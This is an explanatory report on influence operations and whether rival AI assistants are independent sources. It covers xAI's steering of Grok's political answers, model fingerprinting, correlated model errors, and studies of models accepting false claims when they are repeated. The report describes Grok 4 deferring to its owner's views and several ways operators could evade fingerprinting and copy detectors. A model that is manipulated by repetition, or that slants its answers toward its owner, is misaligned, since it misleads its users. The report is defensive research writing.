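In 2024, an NPR story carried by LAist quoted OpenAI's Ben Nimmo saying that AI helped operators with volume and translation but did not solve their main problem, distribution. The cases from 2026 mostly support this view. Adding new accounts without followers does not add an audience, and the IRA's results suggest that most personas in a large network may be useless. The operators whose messages spread furthest got editors, teachers or researchers to pass them on.

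Good text can help an operator gain distribution, however, by persuading an editor to publish it. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled a few years ago to write articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets. People managed it before AI too. OpenAI compared the Iranian operation with "Alice Donovan", an invented journalist in a 2017 Russian campaign, according to the Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists*. With AI, one operator can now maintain seven such writers in fluent English at little cost.

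Schroeder, Cha and colleagues worry more about what personas could do once they had earned trust of their own. People judge what is normal partly by what those around them seem to think, so personas in several communities could make a fringe opinion seem widely held. Language models have also shifted deeply held beliefs in laboratory conversations, and a swarm could hold many such conversations at once if people wanted to talk to its agents. The researchers describe these harms as conditional and expect them to be worse where platforms reward engagement without checking who is speaking.

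Distribution is a weaker limit when the intended audience is small. A thousand personas who harass one journalist need only that journalist to read their messages. Fifty emails from invented residents might change a city councillor's vote, even if nobody else saw them. Platforms that recommend posts from unfamiliar accounts could also give new personas an audience before they have any followers. Requiring accounts to show that a real person runs them would make such crowds harder to create, but it would not have exposed the Social Research Center's employees, because they were real people.

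Personas can also do harm after they are exposed. Daily Kos carried articles by "Hoskins" in its community section. Its founder, Markos Moulitsas, said that members already accused each other of being bots simply because they disagreed. The Iranian operation gave them a better reason for such accusations, and the members they accuse will often be real people.

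## Are rival AI assistants separate sources, and can outsiders tell?

A person who doubts one AI assistant's answer can ask another, and will probably feel more confident if the two agree. How much more confident the person should be depends on what the assistants have in common, which the person can't tell from their names.

### The layers behind an assistant

As Timoneda explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), a company turns an underlying model into an assistant by adding a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with the user's question) and, often, filters that block some requests or change some answers.

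A company can offer an AI assistant that runs on another company's model. Hilton's AI Planner, which helps people plan and book hotel stays, runs on an Anthropic model, a Hilton spokesperson confirmed to Semafor (Capelouto, 2026, *The secret ingredients powering AI chatbots*).

| Layer | Hilton's assistant | What a decision at this layer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Brand | AI Planner | Whom users think they are dealing with |
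| Company that runs it | Hilton | All of that company's assistants |
| Instructions and filters | Hilton's content, and probably rules about off-topic questions | The answers of one assistant |
| Underlying model | Claude Sonnet | Every assistant that runs on the model |
| Developer and its owners | Anthropic | All the developer's future models |

Users seldom learn which model an assistant runs on. Capelouto had dozens of conversations with branded assistants, and nearly all the assistants refused to name their model. The travel company Kayak's assistant credited Kayak, "with a little help from some AI wizards", but a spokesperson later said it runs on OpenAI's technology. Pinterest uses Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which it has adapted with its own data.

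An assistant's behaviour doesn't reliably show which model it runs on. Capelouto wondered whether assistants that avoided political questions were running on Chinese models. Hilton's assistant often declined or cut off questions about China, but it runs on an American model. Many users would want to know where a model comes from, since in a June survey 52% of Americans said they trusted American models and only 9% said they trusted Chinese ones.

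The choice of model arguably doesn't matter when users keep to narrow tasks. A developer's political views have little bearing on a refund or a search through a list of lipsticks. Two hotel assistants with the same model can be independent sources about room prices, because each gets them from its own company's records. But users don't always keep to the task. When Capelouto asked Kayak's assistant whether Taiwan is a sovereign country, it joked about the question and then answered it.

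Amit Jain, who runs the AI company Luma, told Capelouto that full transparency is "impossible to implement". One reason is that a single assistant may use a cheap model to sort requests and a more advanced one to answer them. A one-word label would then be misleading, but the company could still list all the models it uses.

A decision about a shared model can affect many brands at once. If a developer trained a model to favour one airline, every travel assistant built on it might do the same, and the companies behind those assistants might not know why. Markey (2026), a US senator, warned AI companies that advertisers could pay for this kind of training without users being able to tell. His letters describe a risk, not a known case, and OpenAI has said that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers.

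The developer's power also has limits. A brand can override some of the model's habits with its own instructions. A company that runs its own copy of an open model, as Pinterest does, can keep using that copy even if the developer changes later versions.

One company can also put many models behind one brand. Chat & Ask AI, an app with a claimed user base of more than 50 million, is a "wrapper" that lets people choose among models from several larger companies, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Millions of people's privacy rights reportedly compromised in AI app's data breach*. A user who switches models inside such an app might think of the new answer as a second opinion, but the app's operator could give every model the same instruction, and the answers would share a slant that none of the models' developers had chosen. There is no evidence that Chat & Ask AI's operator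 has done this.

### Owners who steer their assistants

The best-documented case of political steering is Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's xAI. The New York Times tested it on 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, using the system prompts xAI had given it at different times in 2025.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how Grok's answer changed on whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok did not pick a side. In June, after Grok told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July, xAI had told Grok to be "politically incorrect", and Grok answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok also told a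 user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

The steering was effective but imprecise. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times article quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). After xAI added the "politically incorrect" instruction, Grok also praised Adolf Hitler. xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction, then restored it a week later.

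A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, answered the same questions much more neutrally. This suggests that most of the slant came from the system prompt rather than the model. A system prompt is also quick to change, and someone other than the owner can change it. In May 2025 one xAI employee added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI removed the passage.

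An owner's opinions can also influence an assistant that hasn't been told to follow them. When asked what it thought, Grok 4 searched for what xAI or Musk had said. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model had reasoned that it should align itself with the company because it was xAI's product. xAI then added an instruction that Grok's answers "must stem from your independent analysis".

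The wording of a system prompt may not reveal a slant. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces one Grok 4 prompt with an instruction to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" when a user tried to force a partisan answer. Few people would object to that instruction, so outsiders need to test what the assistant says. Even then, Timoneda points out, they usually can't tell whether an answer comes from the model's training, the system prompt or a filter. Grok is an unusually clear case because reporters could rerun it with its old prompts. Similar steering of another assistant might be harder to demonstrate.

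Timoneda compared assistants from six developers in 7,500 conversations. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked for an opinion, and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT adapted its position to every user, while Google's Gemma refused to take one. Anthropic's Claude gave strongly conservative users a direct answer 35% of the time but almost never gave one to anyone else. Grok adapted to conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers, whereas an older version, Grok 3, adapted to both.

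All six assistants went along with the user's opinion about pineapple on pizza, so their restraint on politics reflects a policy rather than an inability to take sides. On abortion, at least, the developers have chosen such different policies that their assistants can hardly be a single source under several names. But a conservative who asked both GPT and Grok about abortion would probably get conservative views from both, because both would be going along with the user's opinion.

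xAI also publishes Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares how it and Wikipedia describe the Ohio governor Mike DeWine signing an abortion ban. Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling DeWine "a longstanding pro-life advocate", and a program that classifies political text judged it almost certain that the writer supports conservatives. It judged the same thing almost impossible for Wikipedia's sentence. One sentence can't establish a pattern, and the description of DeWine may well be accurate. Still, a reader who checks Grok's answer in Grokipedia has consulted the same company twice. xAI doesn't hide this common ownership, but the reader may not think of it.

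### Agreement without common control

Assistants can agree even if nobody has steered them, because developers train their models on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

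Having the same developer explained only a little of this, raising agreement by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller one after adjusting for other features. Accurate models agreed on their errors more than less accurate ones did, even when different companies had made them.

In Kohli's panel of nine models, too, the three pairs with the most closely correlated errors each matched models from different companies. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini had the highest correlation. Keeping only the best model from each company reduced the panel from the equivalent of 2.2 independent votes to 1.9. By a rough estimate, ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of task, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models.

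Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect, and the arithmetic shows why. If two models each accept a false claim with probability p, and their errors have correlation r, the probability that both accept it is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, both accept 4% of them when their errors are uncorrelated, 8.2% at a correlation of 0.26 and 9.8% at 0.36. The measured rates of shared error were 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. With a second way of reading the verdicts,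 pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Someone who wants a useful second opinion may therefore do better to look for a more accurate model than for one from a different company.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. An investigator asks two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models answer yes to both questions, they have both answered the same question wrongly. The method misses errors when the models' wrong answers are consistent with each other, so it can only establish a minimum number of shared errors.

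A majority vote among assistants can be less accurate than one good assistant. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user would have had no easy way to tell which one was right.

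These figures probably overstate how much the models share a distinctive blind spot. Some wrong options are tempting, so people would also tend to choose them. Some questions have a mistake in the answer key, so models that answer correctly are all marked wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, missed six of 46 difficult science questions. The paper's suggested explanations include shared training biases, common misconceptions and flawed questions, but it has too few examples to distinguish between them.

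Evidence about open-ended answers is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that different models often gave strikingly similar replies, sometimes sharing whole phrases. In its best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time mostly answered with a river or a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request naturally resemble each other. Even replies that expressed different ideas passed the original paper's similarity threshold 20–32% of the time. Overall, replies to the same request passed it two to three times as often, so the objection doesn't explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models and found that 80.5% included a river, although time was one of the least varied of the 12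 topics they tried. They don't think the original evidence establishes a hivemind, partly because it includes no human answers for comparison. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that made this comparison and found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

Rival assistants that search the web can also agree because they repeat an error from the same page.

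### How a fingerprint works

Matching errors can also suggest that two products share a model. Kim and colleagues noticed that Text Unicorn, from Google, and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. For two related Meta models, the figure was 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the Google and Writer models. One company might have used the other's model, but a mix-up in the leaderboard's records could also explain the match.

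Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, turn this kind of clue into a test. It estimates whether a suspect assistant runs on a known source model or on one derived from it. To build the fingerprint, an investigator:

1. takes 3,000 four-option questions from MMLU, a public exam of general knowledge
2. puts each question to the source model four times, rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter, and keeps the questions on which the model consistently chooses the same option
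3. compares the model's internal score for its chosen option with the score for the runner-up, and keeps the questions with a clear gap, because further training is less likely to change those answers
4. discards every question that the source model answers correctly, along with those on which an unrelated model often makes the same mistake
5. ranks the remaining questions and keeps the best 40.

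The fourth step matters because good models give the same correct answers and make many of the same errors, so only the source model's unusual errors help to identify it.

The investigator then puts the 40 questions to the suspect in the same four rotations, which gives 160 answers. The alignment score is the share of those answers that match the source model's choices:

alignment score = matching answers / (40 × 4)

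If 120 answers match, for example, the score is 0.75. A refusal counts as a mismatch.

One demonstration compared two models with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. A version of Qwen-2.5-7B with further training in following instructions chose the same answer as the original on 39 of the 40 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which Zhang and colleagues class as unrelated, matched the original on 10, about what random guessing would produce. With 40 randomly chosen questions, the result was much less clear, with 32 matches for the further-trained version and 21 for Qwen3-1.7B.

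The main trial compared 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, and 98 of the pairs were related. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma detected 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%), while the best of four older methods detected 19%. Part of that gap came from differences in how the models received their questions. When every model received plain text, the best older method detected 82% and Stemma detected 90%. In a separate trial with varied system prompts and settings, Stemma detected 93.5% of related pairs.

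A false-alarm rate of 1% is still a problem for anyone who tests many assistants. Suppose an investigator checks 1,000, of which ten run on the source model. The test would correctly flag about nine and wrongly flag about ten, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues say a Stemma score should not be the sole basis for attributing a model.

### Where fingerprinting fails

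Stemma needs the source model's internal scores. Anyone can get these for a model they can download, but developers of closed models generally don't release them in full. The method therefore suits a developer looking for copies of its own model better than a reporter comparing two closed assistants. Zhang and colleagues tested only models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), much smaller than those behind the leading assistants.

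The test also assumes that the company running the suspect assistant hasn't adapted it to avoid detection. The questions come from a public exam, so a company could train its assistant to answer that kind of question differently. An honest company could also defeat the test by accident, for example if its hotel assistant responded to all 40 exam questions by steering the conversation back to booking and so scored zero.

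ZeroPrint, a method from *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of these problems because it needs only written answers from both models. It replaces words in a question with near-equivalents and measures how the answers change. In the Stemma comparison, where it was one of the older methods, it detected only 19% of related pairs. Shao and colleagues explain that written answers lose much of the information in a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Tests that read the weights directly are nearly perfect, but outsiders can't run them on a closed assistant.

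Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, ask an assistant about its own subject rather than something off-topic. Their method puts the same questions to a set of known models, has them continue the assistant's answers, and asks follow-up questions. It then picks the model whose replies are most similar to the assistant's. With 27 candidate models, its first choice was right 80.6% of the time, and the right model was among its top five 92.1% of the time.

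Asking an assistant which model it uses is less reliable than fingerprinting, because it may not answer and models can be wrong about what they are. In tests reported in *Invisible Traces* (Bhardwaj and Mishra, 2025), an automated interrogation identified the right model only 32% of the time, while a combination of two fingerprinting methods reached about 86%. Bhardwaj and Mishra also note that real products may send easy questions to one model and hard ones to another, or pass one model's answer through a second. Products may also replace their models often. A fingerprint may therefore be accurate for only some questions, or for only a few weeks.

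### What a shared model says about ownership

A shared model doesn't show that two assistants have the same owner, just as a shared wire agency doesn't show that two newspapers do. A fingerprint test that finds the same model behind two assistants is good evidence that they may make the same mistakes, but very weak evidence that one person decides what both say.

Running on different models doesn't show that two assistants have different owners, either. Chat & Ask AI has one operator but offers models from several companies. In the Stemma demonstration, Alibaba had made both the source model and the "unrelated" one, so even a correct finding that the two were unrelated would have been misleading about ownership. Someone who wanted two assistants to look independent could license models from two developers.

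A shared odd instruction would be a better clue. If two assistants on different models recommended the same obscure supplement, or avoided the same politician's name, they might have a common operator. They might also have drawn on the same promotional pages, so an investigator would still need company records, payments or shared accounts to establish who operates them.

### Has anyone secretly run rival assistants?

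Nobody appears to have documented a case of one actor trying to shape opinion by secretly running several supposedly rival AI assistants, so the scenario is a projection. The nearest known cases are commercial scams.

In 2023 AppleInsider reported that a researcher, Kleber, had found one person using eight developer accounts to fill Apple's Mac App Store with very similar chatbot apps. TechRadar's *Watch out* later described apps that imitated the branding of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and said several of the developer accounts might belong to one group. Bellingcat's *Meta's Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) linked two more companies to a family of apps that Meta had attributed to one Hong Kong firm. The app stores listed one app in this family as an AI chat product, but its advertisements offered to make nude images of real women without their consent.

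These cases show that one operator can sell several AI products under separate accounts, but not that anyone has coordinated what the products say about politics. The Mac operator probably wanted more places in the store's search results, just as the AutoBait group wanted more sites to sell advertising on.

A political version is already technically possible. An operator could set up several companies, give each an assistant with its own name and manner, license different models, and put the same few sentences about a candidate in every system prompt. The assistants could disagree about most things and still give the same answer about the candidate. Fingerprinting would correctly find that the models were unrelated, so it would not reveal the shared operator.

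The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Investigators found duplicated articles on pink slime sites by comparing public pages, but an assistant answers in private and can adapt its answers to each user. To find a shared slant, someone would have to suspect particular assistants and ask them all the same questions.

Attracting users would be harder than building the assistants. People can already choose from well-known assistants, and few would have reason to consult two unknown ones and compare their answers. An operator could avoid that problem by buying apps that people already use, as Brown Brothers Media did with specialist news sites.

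## Do readers and AI systems notice that many sources are one?

To correct for hidden common ownership, a reader has to discover that several sources share an origin and then give their agreement less weight. Most experiments test only the second step, because they tell participants where each claim came from. Operators of hidden networks try hard to conceal this, so people would probably do worse with a real network than in the laboratory.

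### Four articles, one expert

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 American adults invented news articles about the Japanese economy. One group read four articles predicting that the economy would keep improving, each citing a different expert, and one article predicting that it wouldn't. A second group read the same five articles, but the four optimistic ones all cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would continue to improve.

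The second group was 13 points more confident than the third, although both had heard from one optimistic expert and one pessimistic one. If readers had counted only experts, the two groups would have given similar ratings. The group with four optimistic experts was 15 points more confident than the third, and its 2-point lead over the second was small enough to be chance.

Participants hadn't simply missed the repetition. The articles showed each expert's name in blue, like a link, and when participants were later given a list of ten names, they did much better than chance at picking the ones they had seen.

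Their confidence may have a sensible reason. If journalists check experts before citing them, four journalists citing the same expert gives readers some reason to trust that person. To make this explanation less likely, Yousif and colleagues replaced the articles with student essays about a Swedish tax policy and told participants that the students had been instructed to cite their sources. All the essays in favour contained the same six facts. The gap between four sources and one was 1 point. In a third experiment, again about Japan, participants had to identify the sources before giving their rating, and the gap was 3 points.

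None of these gaps is statistically significant, but people may still have partly discounted the repetition. Together, the three experiments are compatible with a true gap of up to about 5 points, compared with the 12 to 15 points that four separate sources added. An extra analysis of the third experiment, which left out the most extreme ratings, did find a partial discount.

In the fourth experiment, participants first said whether several articles would be more believable if each had its own source or if they all shared one. Half chose separate sources, 16% chose the single source, and a third thought it made no difference. Those who chose separate sources then gave ratings 20 points above the no-consensus group if they read articles citing four experts, and 14 points above it if the articles cited only one. Yousif and colleagues conclude that people fall for the illusion even when they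 know better. But that comparison had only about 40 people per group, so a real 6-point difference could easily have failed to reach statistical significance.

A fifth experiment, which used articles about whether a bear had appeared on a school campus, had a very different result. The sources were students who said they had or hadn't seen it. Four eyewitnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while one eyewitness cited in four articles raised it by only 4. This may be because readers can easily see that four retellings of one sighting are still one sighting, whereas four writers who repeat an economic forecast might each have thought about it and agreed.

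Much of what front outlets publish is judgement, which makes it closer to the forecast example than to the bear example. For instance, the Alaska Navigator claimed that Senator Sullivan led the fight against fentanyl trafficking, which is a judgement about who deserves credit. A reader might take each site that repeats the claim as another opinion in its favour.

### Correlation neglect

Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the failure to allow for information that sources share. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann studied it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), using numbers instead of articles so that they could calculate the size of people's errors. Several computers made imprecise estimates of an unknown number. Participants saw the first computer's estimate directly but learned about the others only through intermediaries, each of which reported the average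 of the first estimate and one other.

Suppose the four computers estimate 400, 100, 100 and 200, an average of 200. The participant sees 400 from the first computer, and then 250, 250 and 300 from the intermediaries. Averaging those figures gives 300, which is too high because all four include the first estimate. A careful participant can recover each hidden estimate by doubling the intermediary's report and subtracting 400.

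Many participants double-counted the first estimate even though they knew how the intermediaries worked. Others got it right, so individual errors varied widely around the average. Most participants could do the arithmetic but approached the problem the wrong way. They did much better when Enke and Zimmermann directed their attention to the separate estimates behind the reports.

The intermediaries resemble real outlets more closely than the four articles with one expert do. A site that mixes an operator's claim with some of its own reporting gives readers both new information and repetition, and even readers who know about the common operator may not be able to tell them apart.

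### When people do discount copies

Later work suggests that the illusion of consensus is weaker than the first experiments implied. According to Connor Desai and colleagues, a 2022 study by Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes found that separate sources persuaded people more than a repeated one did, but only when the materials strongly emphasised their independence. Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* adds that explaining how the original sources used evidence to reach their conclusions reduced the illusion. In 2025 Alister and colleagues found a small average preference for separate experts in mock social media posts, which came from the 23% of participants who consistently gave separate experts more weight.

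In their written explanations, many of the other participants treated an expert as especially credible because so many people cited that expert. This is reasonable when scientists cite another scientist, but an operator can create the same impression by having all its sites quote one person. CopyCop did something similar when its imitation Armenian party site linked to its imitation French news site as "French media reports".

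Most of these experiments used three or four supporting sources. Connor Desai and colleagues therefore tested up to ten, in invented social media posts about genetically modified crops. Participants first saw one post on each side and rated the claim that the crops are a good idea. They then saw three batches of three more posts in favour and rated the claim again after each batch. Every post came from a different news outlet. One group saw posts that each cited a new expert, while the other saw posts that all cited the same expert.

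Confidence rose in both groups after the first batch. It then levelled off among people who kept seeing the same expert, but continued to rise among people who saw new ones. A second experiment, in which the posts opposed the crops, had much the same result. So an operator would gain about as much from the first few repetitions as from real independent support, but little from later ones.

However, these participants were unusually alert, because Connor Desai and colleagues excluded people in the repeated-expert group who later recalled more than two names or the wrong ones. That suits a study of how people weigh repetition they have noticed, but it also removes some people whom a real network would fool.

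People may also be more suspicious of agreement when they can see others copying each other. In an information cascade, people follow earlier choices instead of relying on their own knowledge. Richardson and colleagues (2025) describe mixed evidence on whether people guard against cascades, but suggest that ordinary social knowledge can help. Adults know that others sometimes agree to fit in, or because someone important spoke first. They can't apply this knowledge to twenty sites that appear unconnected.

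People are therefore most likely to discount repetition if the claim is about something a witness saw, if the repetition continues for a long time, or if somebody points out the shared source and the reasoning is simple. The operator of a hidden network has considerable control over all three conditions, because it can publish judgements rather than reports of checkable events, show each reader only a few of its sites, and hide the connection between them.

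### How AI models count reprints

An AI assistant that searches the web has to make the same kind of judgement before it answers. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether four language models mistake reprints for confirmation. Each model read a claim, along with reports of it from invented news outlets, and had to say whether the claim was true or false.

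The most informative test used 80 false claims about invented people, whom the models couldn't have learned about in training. Some prompts contained one report. Others contained three, five or ten word-for-word copies under different outlets' names, or three reports with different wording. Some prompts also included a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and were one source. The table shows the share of false claims that each model accepted.

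| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 3 different wordings | 3 copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. They accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates because they had no way to tell them apart. Believing a single report may therefore be reasonable or gullible, depending on how reliable one considers an unknown outlet. Accepting more claims after three copies of a report than after one is more clearly a mistake, because by the Bayesian standard the copies add almost no evidence. Llama 3.2 and phi4, both fairly small models, made this mistake on a large scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro's increase could be due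 to chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash already believed nearly everything after one report.

The result held when phi4 could answer "Unsure" as well as yes or no. It chose "Unsure" for 68% of the claims after one report but only 4% after three copies.

The outlets' names had a large effect on the two smaller models. When all three copies carried the same outlet's name, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. When the same text appeared under three different names, Llama 3.2 accepted 71% and phi4 accepted 90%. A network of front outlets provides such different names at very little cost to its operator.

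The note about the shared source made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted the claims less often, especially with ten copies, where its acceptance rate fell to 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped accepting the claims altogether. This was an overreaction, because three reprints of one story should count about as much as one report, which it accepted 64% of the time. With the note, it also rejected every true claim about an invented person. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story rather than as information about the number of sources.

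For some models, a table listing each report's original source, with no instructions for using it, worked better than the note. With the table, Llama 3.2 accepted 42% of the claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1%, but phi4 still accepted 88%. So an AI company can't assume that a model will make good use of accurate information about where reports came from.

### Models that discount some messages

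The same experiments contain some evidence of scepticism. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted three differently worded reports more often than three identical ones, and adding a false note that the identical reports were independent did not change this. When the identical copies appeared under the names of Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, acceptance fell to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 55% for phi4. Metales and colleagues suggest that the models may have treated identical text from three rival agencies as suspicious. The two smaller models also accepted ten copies less often than three.

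An operator could easily avoid this scepticism by having a language model reword each article. Three differently worded reports convinced Gemini 2.5 Pro every time, and they still convinced it 36% of the time when they came with a note that they were rewrites of one story.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026), which covers twelve models, found a more general discount. Pieces of evidence given one after another moved the models' answers less than the sum of their separate effects. This offers some protection against repetition, but it isn't the same as recognising a common origin, because a model that gives less weight to every later message will also undervalue a second independent witness.

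Kawada and Kellis also found that a wrong answer is more persuasive to a model that already rated it likely. Rival AI assistants tend to make the same errors, so an assistant asked to check another's answer may be especially likely to accept a mistake in it.

A model that recognises a problem may not act on it, either. On some logic problems, models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to judge it still adopted it 93–100% of the time when solving the problem. The participants who said separate sources were more believable but then gave a single source nearly as much weight may have had a similar difficulty.

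Repeating a claim may sway a model even when the repetitions don't appear to come from separate sources. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, had six small open models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them six lines asserting the same wrong answer and asked again. Just asking a model to double-check overturned 10.3% of the answers that had been correct, while the six lines, with no named speaker, overturned 66.5%. Crediting the lines to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on reduced that share to 57.4%, and crediting them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%.

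In some comparisons, repeating one line was more persuasive than adding new speakers. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that three copies from one outlet made no difference to Llama 3.2, but the tasks were different. In their main tests, Hu and Qu pushed the wrong answer that the model already thought most likely, whereas a model had no earlier beliefs about the invented people in the other study's claims. This can't be the whole explanation, because pushing a randomly chosen wrong answer still overturned 60.7% of the correct answers. Both studies found that models don't simply count independent sources, but their findings differ on what the models respond to instead.

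### Showing the model one copy

If a model can't discount copies, software can remove them before the model receives them. Metales and colleagues grouped reports into chains of copies and gave the model only the earliest report from each chain. They tested this on 15,084 real news articles into which they had inserted claims. The table gives the share of false claims that the models accepted.

| How the false claim spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
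|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| AI rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| AI rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Two colluding outlets | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The filter also lowered acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and by 10 points for Llama 3.2. Repetition had raised Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims as well as false ones, so removing it lowered both.

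The result for reprints is somewhat too favorable, because the software that removed the copies had also been used to find those chains. The rewrites didn't have this problem. In a separate simulation that included all four models, the filter reduced acceptance of copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points. It helped Gemini 2.5 Flash least, because removing later copies does little for a model that accepts the first report.

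Ordinary news contains a lot of copying too. Of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019, the software linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. Metales and colleagues classified 150 linked pairs with an AI assistant's help. Of these, 52 were wire stories, 40 came from titles in the same media group, and 27 were false matches, mostly because the pages shared login text or other standard wording. A system that treats every match as a sign of deception would therefore flag many honest newspapers.

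### Why rewriting defeats a text detector

The software that found these reprints breaks each article into overlapping runs of five words. It then estimates what share of the runs in two articles appear in both, and links the articles if the share is at least 60%.

The detector scores two texts by the runs of five words they share. It caught 92% of reprints in which a newspaper had cut the end off a wire story, because that edit leaves most of the runs intact. But "The mayor resigned on Tuesday after the audit" and "Following the audit, the mayor stepped down Tuesday" share no run, so their score is 0 even though they mean the same thing. Metales and colleagues then had phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrite 200 articles. The typical score was 0.04 to 0.06, and the detector missed all 600 rewrites.

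The table's better results for rewrites come from a second test, which ignores wording and compares names, numbers, dates and quotations. It gives the later article a novelty score, which is the share of these items that don't appear in the earlier one. An article with two new items out of ten scores 0.2. The test flags any article that scores below 0.4 as a copy. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

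An operator can weaken this test by telling the AI to add plausible names and figures. When phi4 was told to do this, the share of its rewrites that the test caught fell to 74%. The test also recognised only 17% of the articles that human journalists had based on the same wire story or press release, because journalists usually add their own details. It therefore works well for one kind of AI rewriting but is a poor way to tell whether two articles have a common source.

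If the detector misses even one copy, the model receives two apparent sources instead of one. If it catches each of ten copies 92% of the time, independently, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. An operator could raise that chance by publishing more copies. In the second test, however, the misses were concentrated in rewrites of certain articles, so the detector caught every copy in more networks than this calculation suggests.

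### Collusion without copying

The filter made almost no difference to two colluding outlets, because neither had copied the other. An operator can give two writers, or two AI models, the same one-line accusation and have each write a separate article. The articles may share only the accusation and the accused person's name, as two honest reports of a real event can.

A stricter filter would start to merge honest reports that really confirm each other. Metales and colleagues describe collusion as unsolved and suggest looking beyond the text, at ownership, publication times and shared errors. Requiring two separate chains before believing a claim, with no further judgement, let in 99% of the colluding lies and excluded half of the true claims.

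A coordinated network can create a false belief without publishing the false claim. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, used AI to arrange accurate fragments of news into misleading sequences of posts. Several accounts controlled by one operator then published the posts in a simulated feed. In one case, the posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the beginning of the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo and later reported his death. An AI model reading the feed concluded that he was the first victim, although none of the posts had established this.

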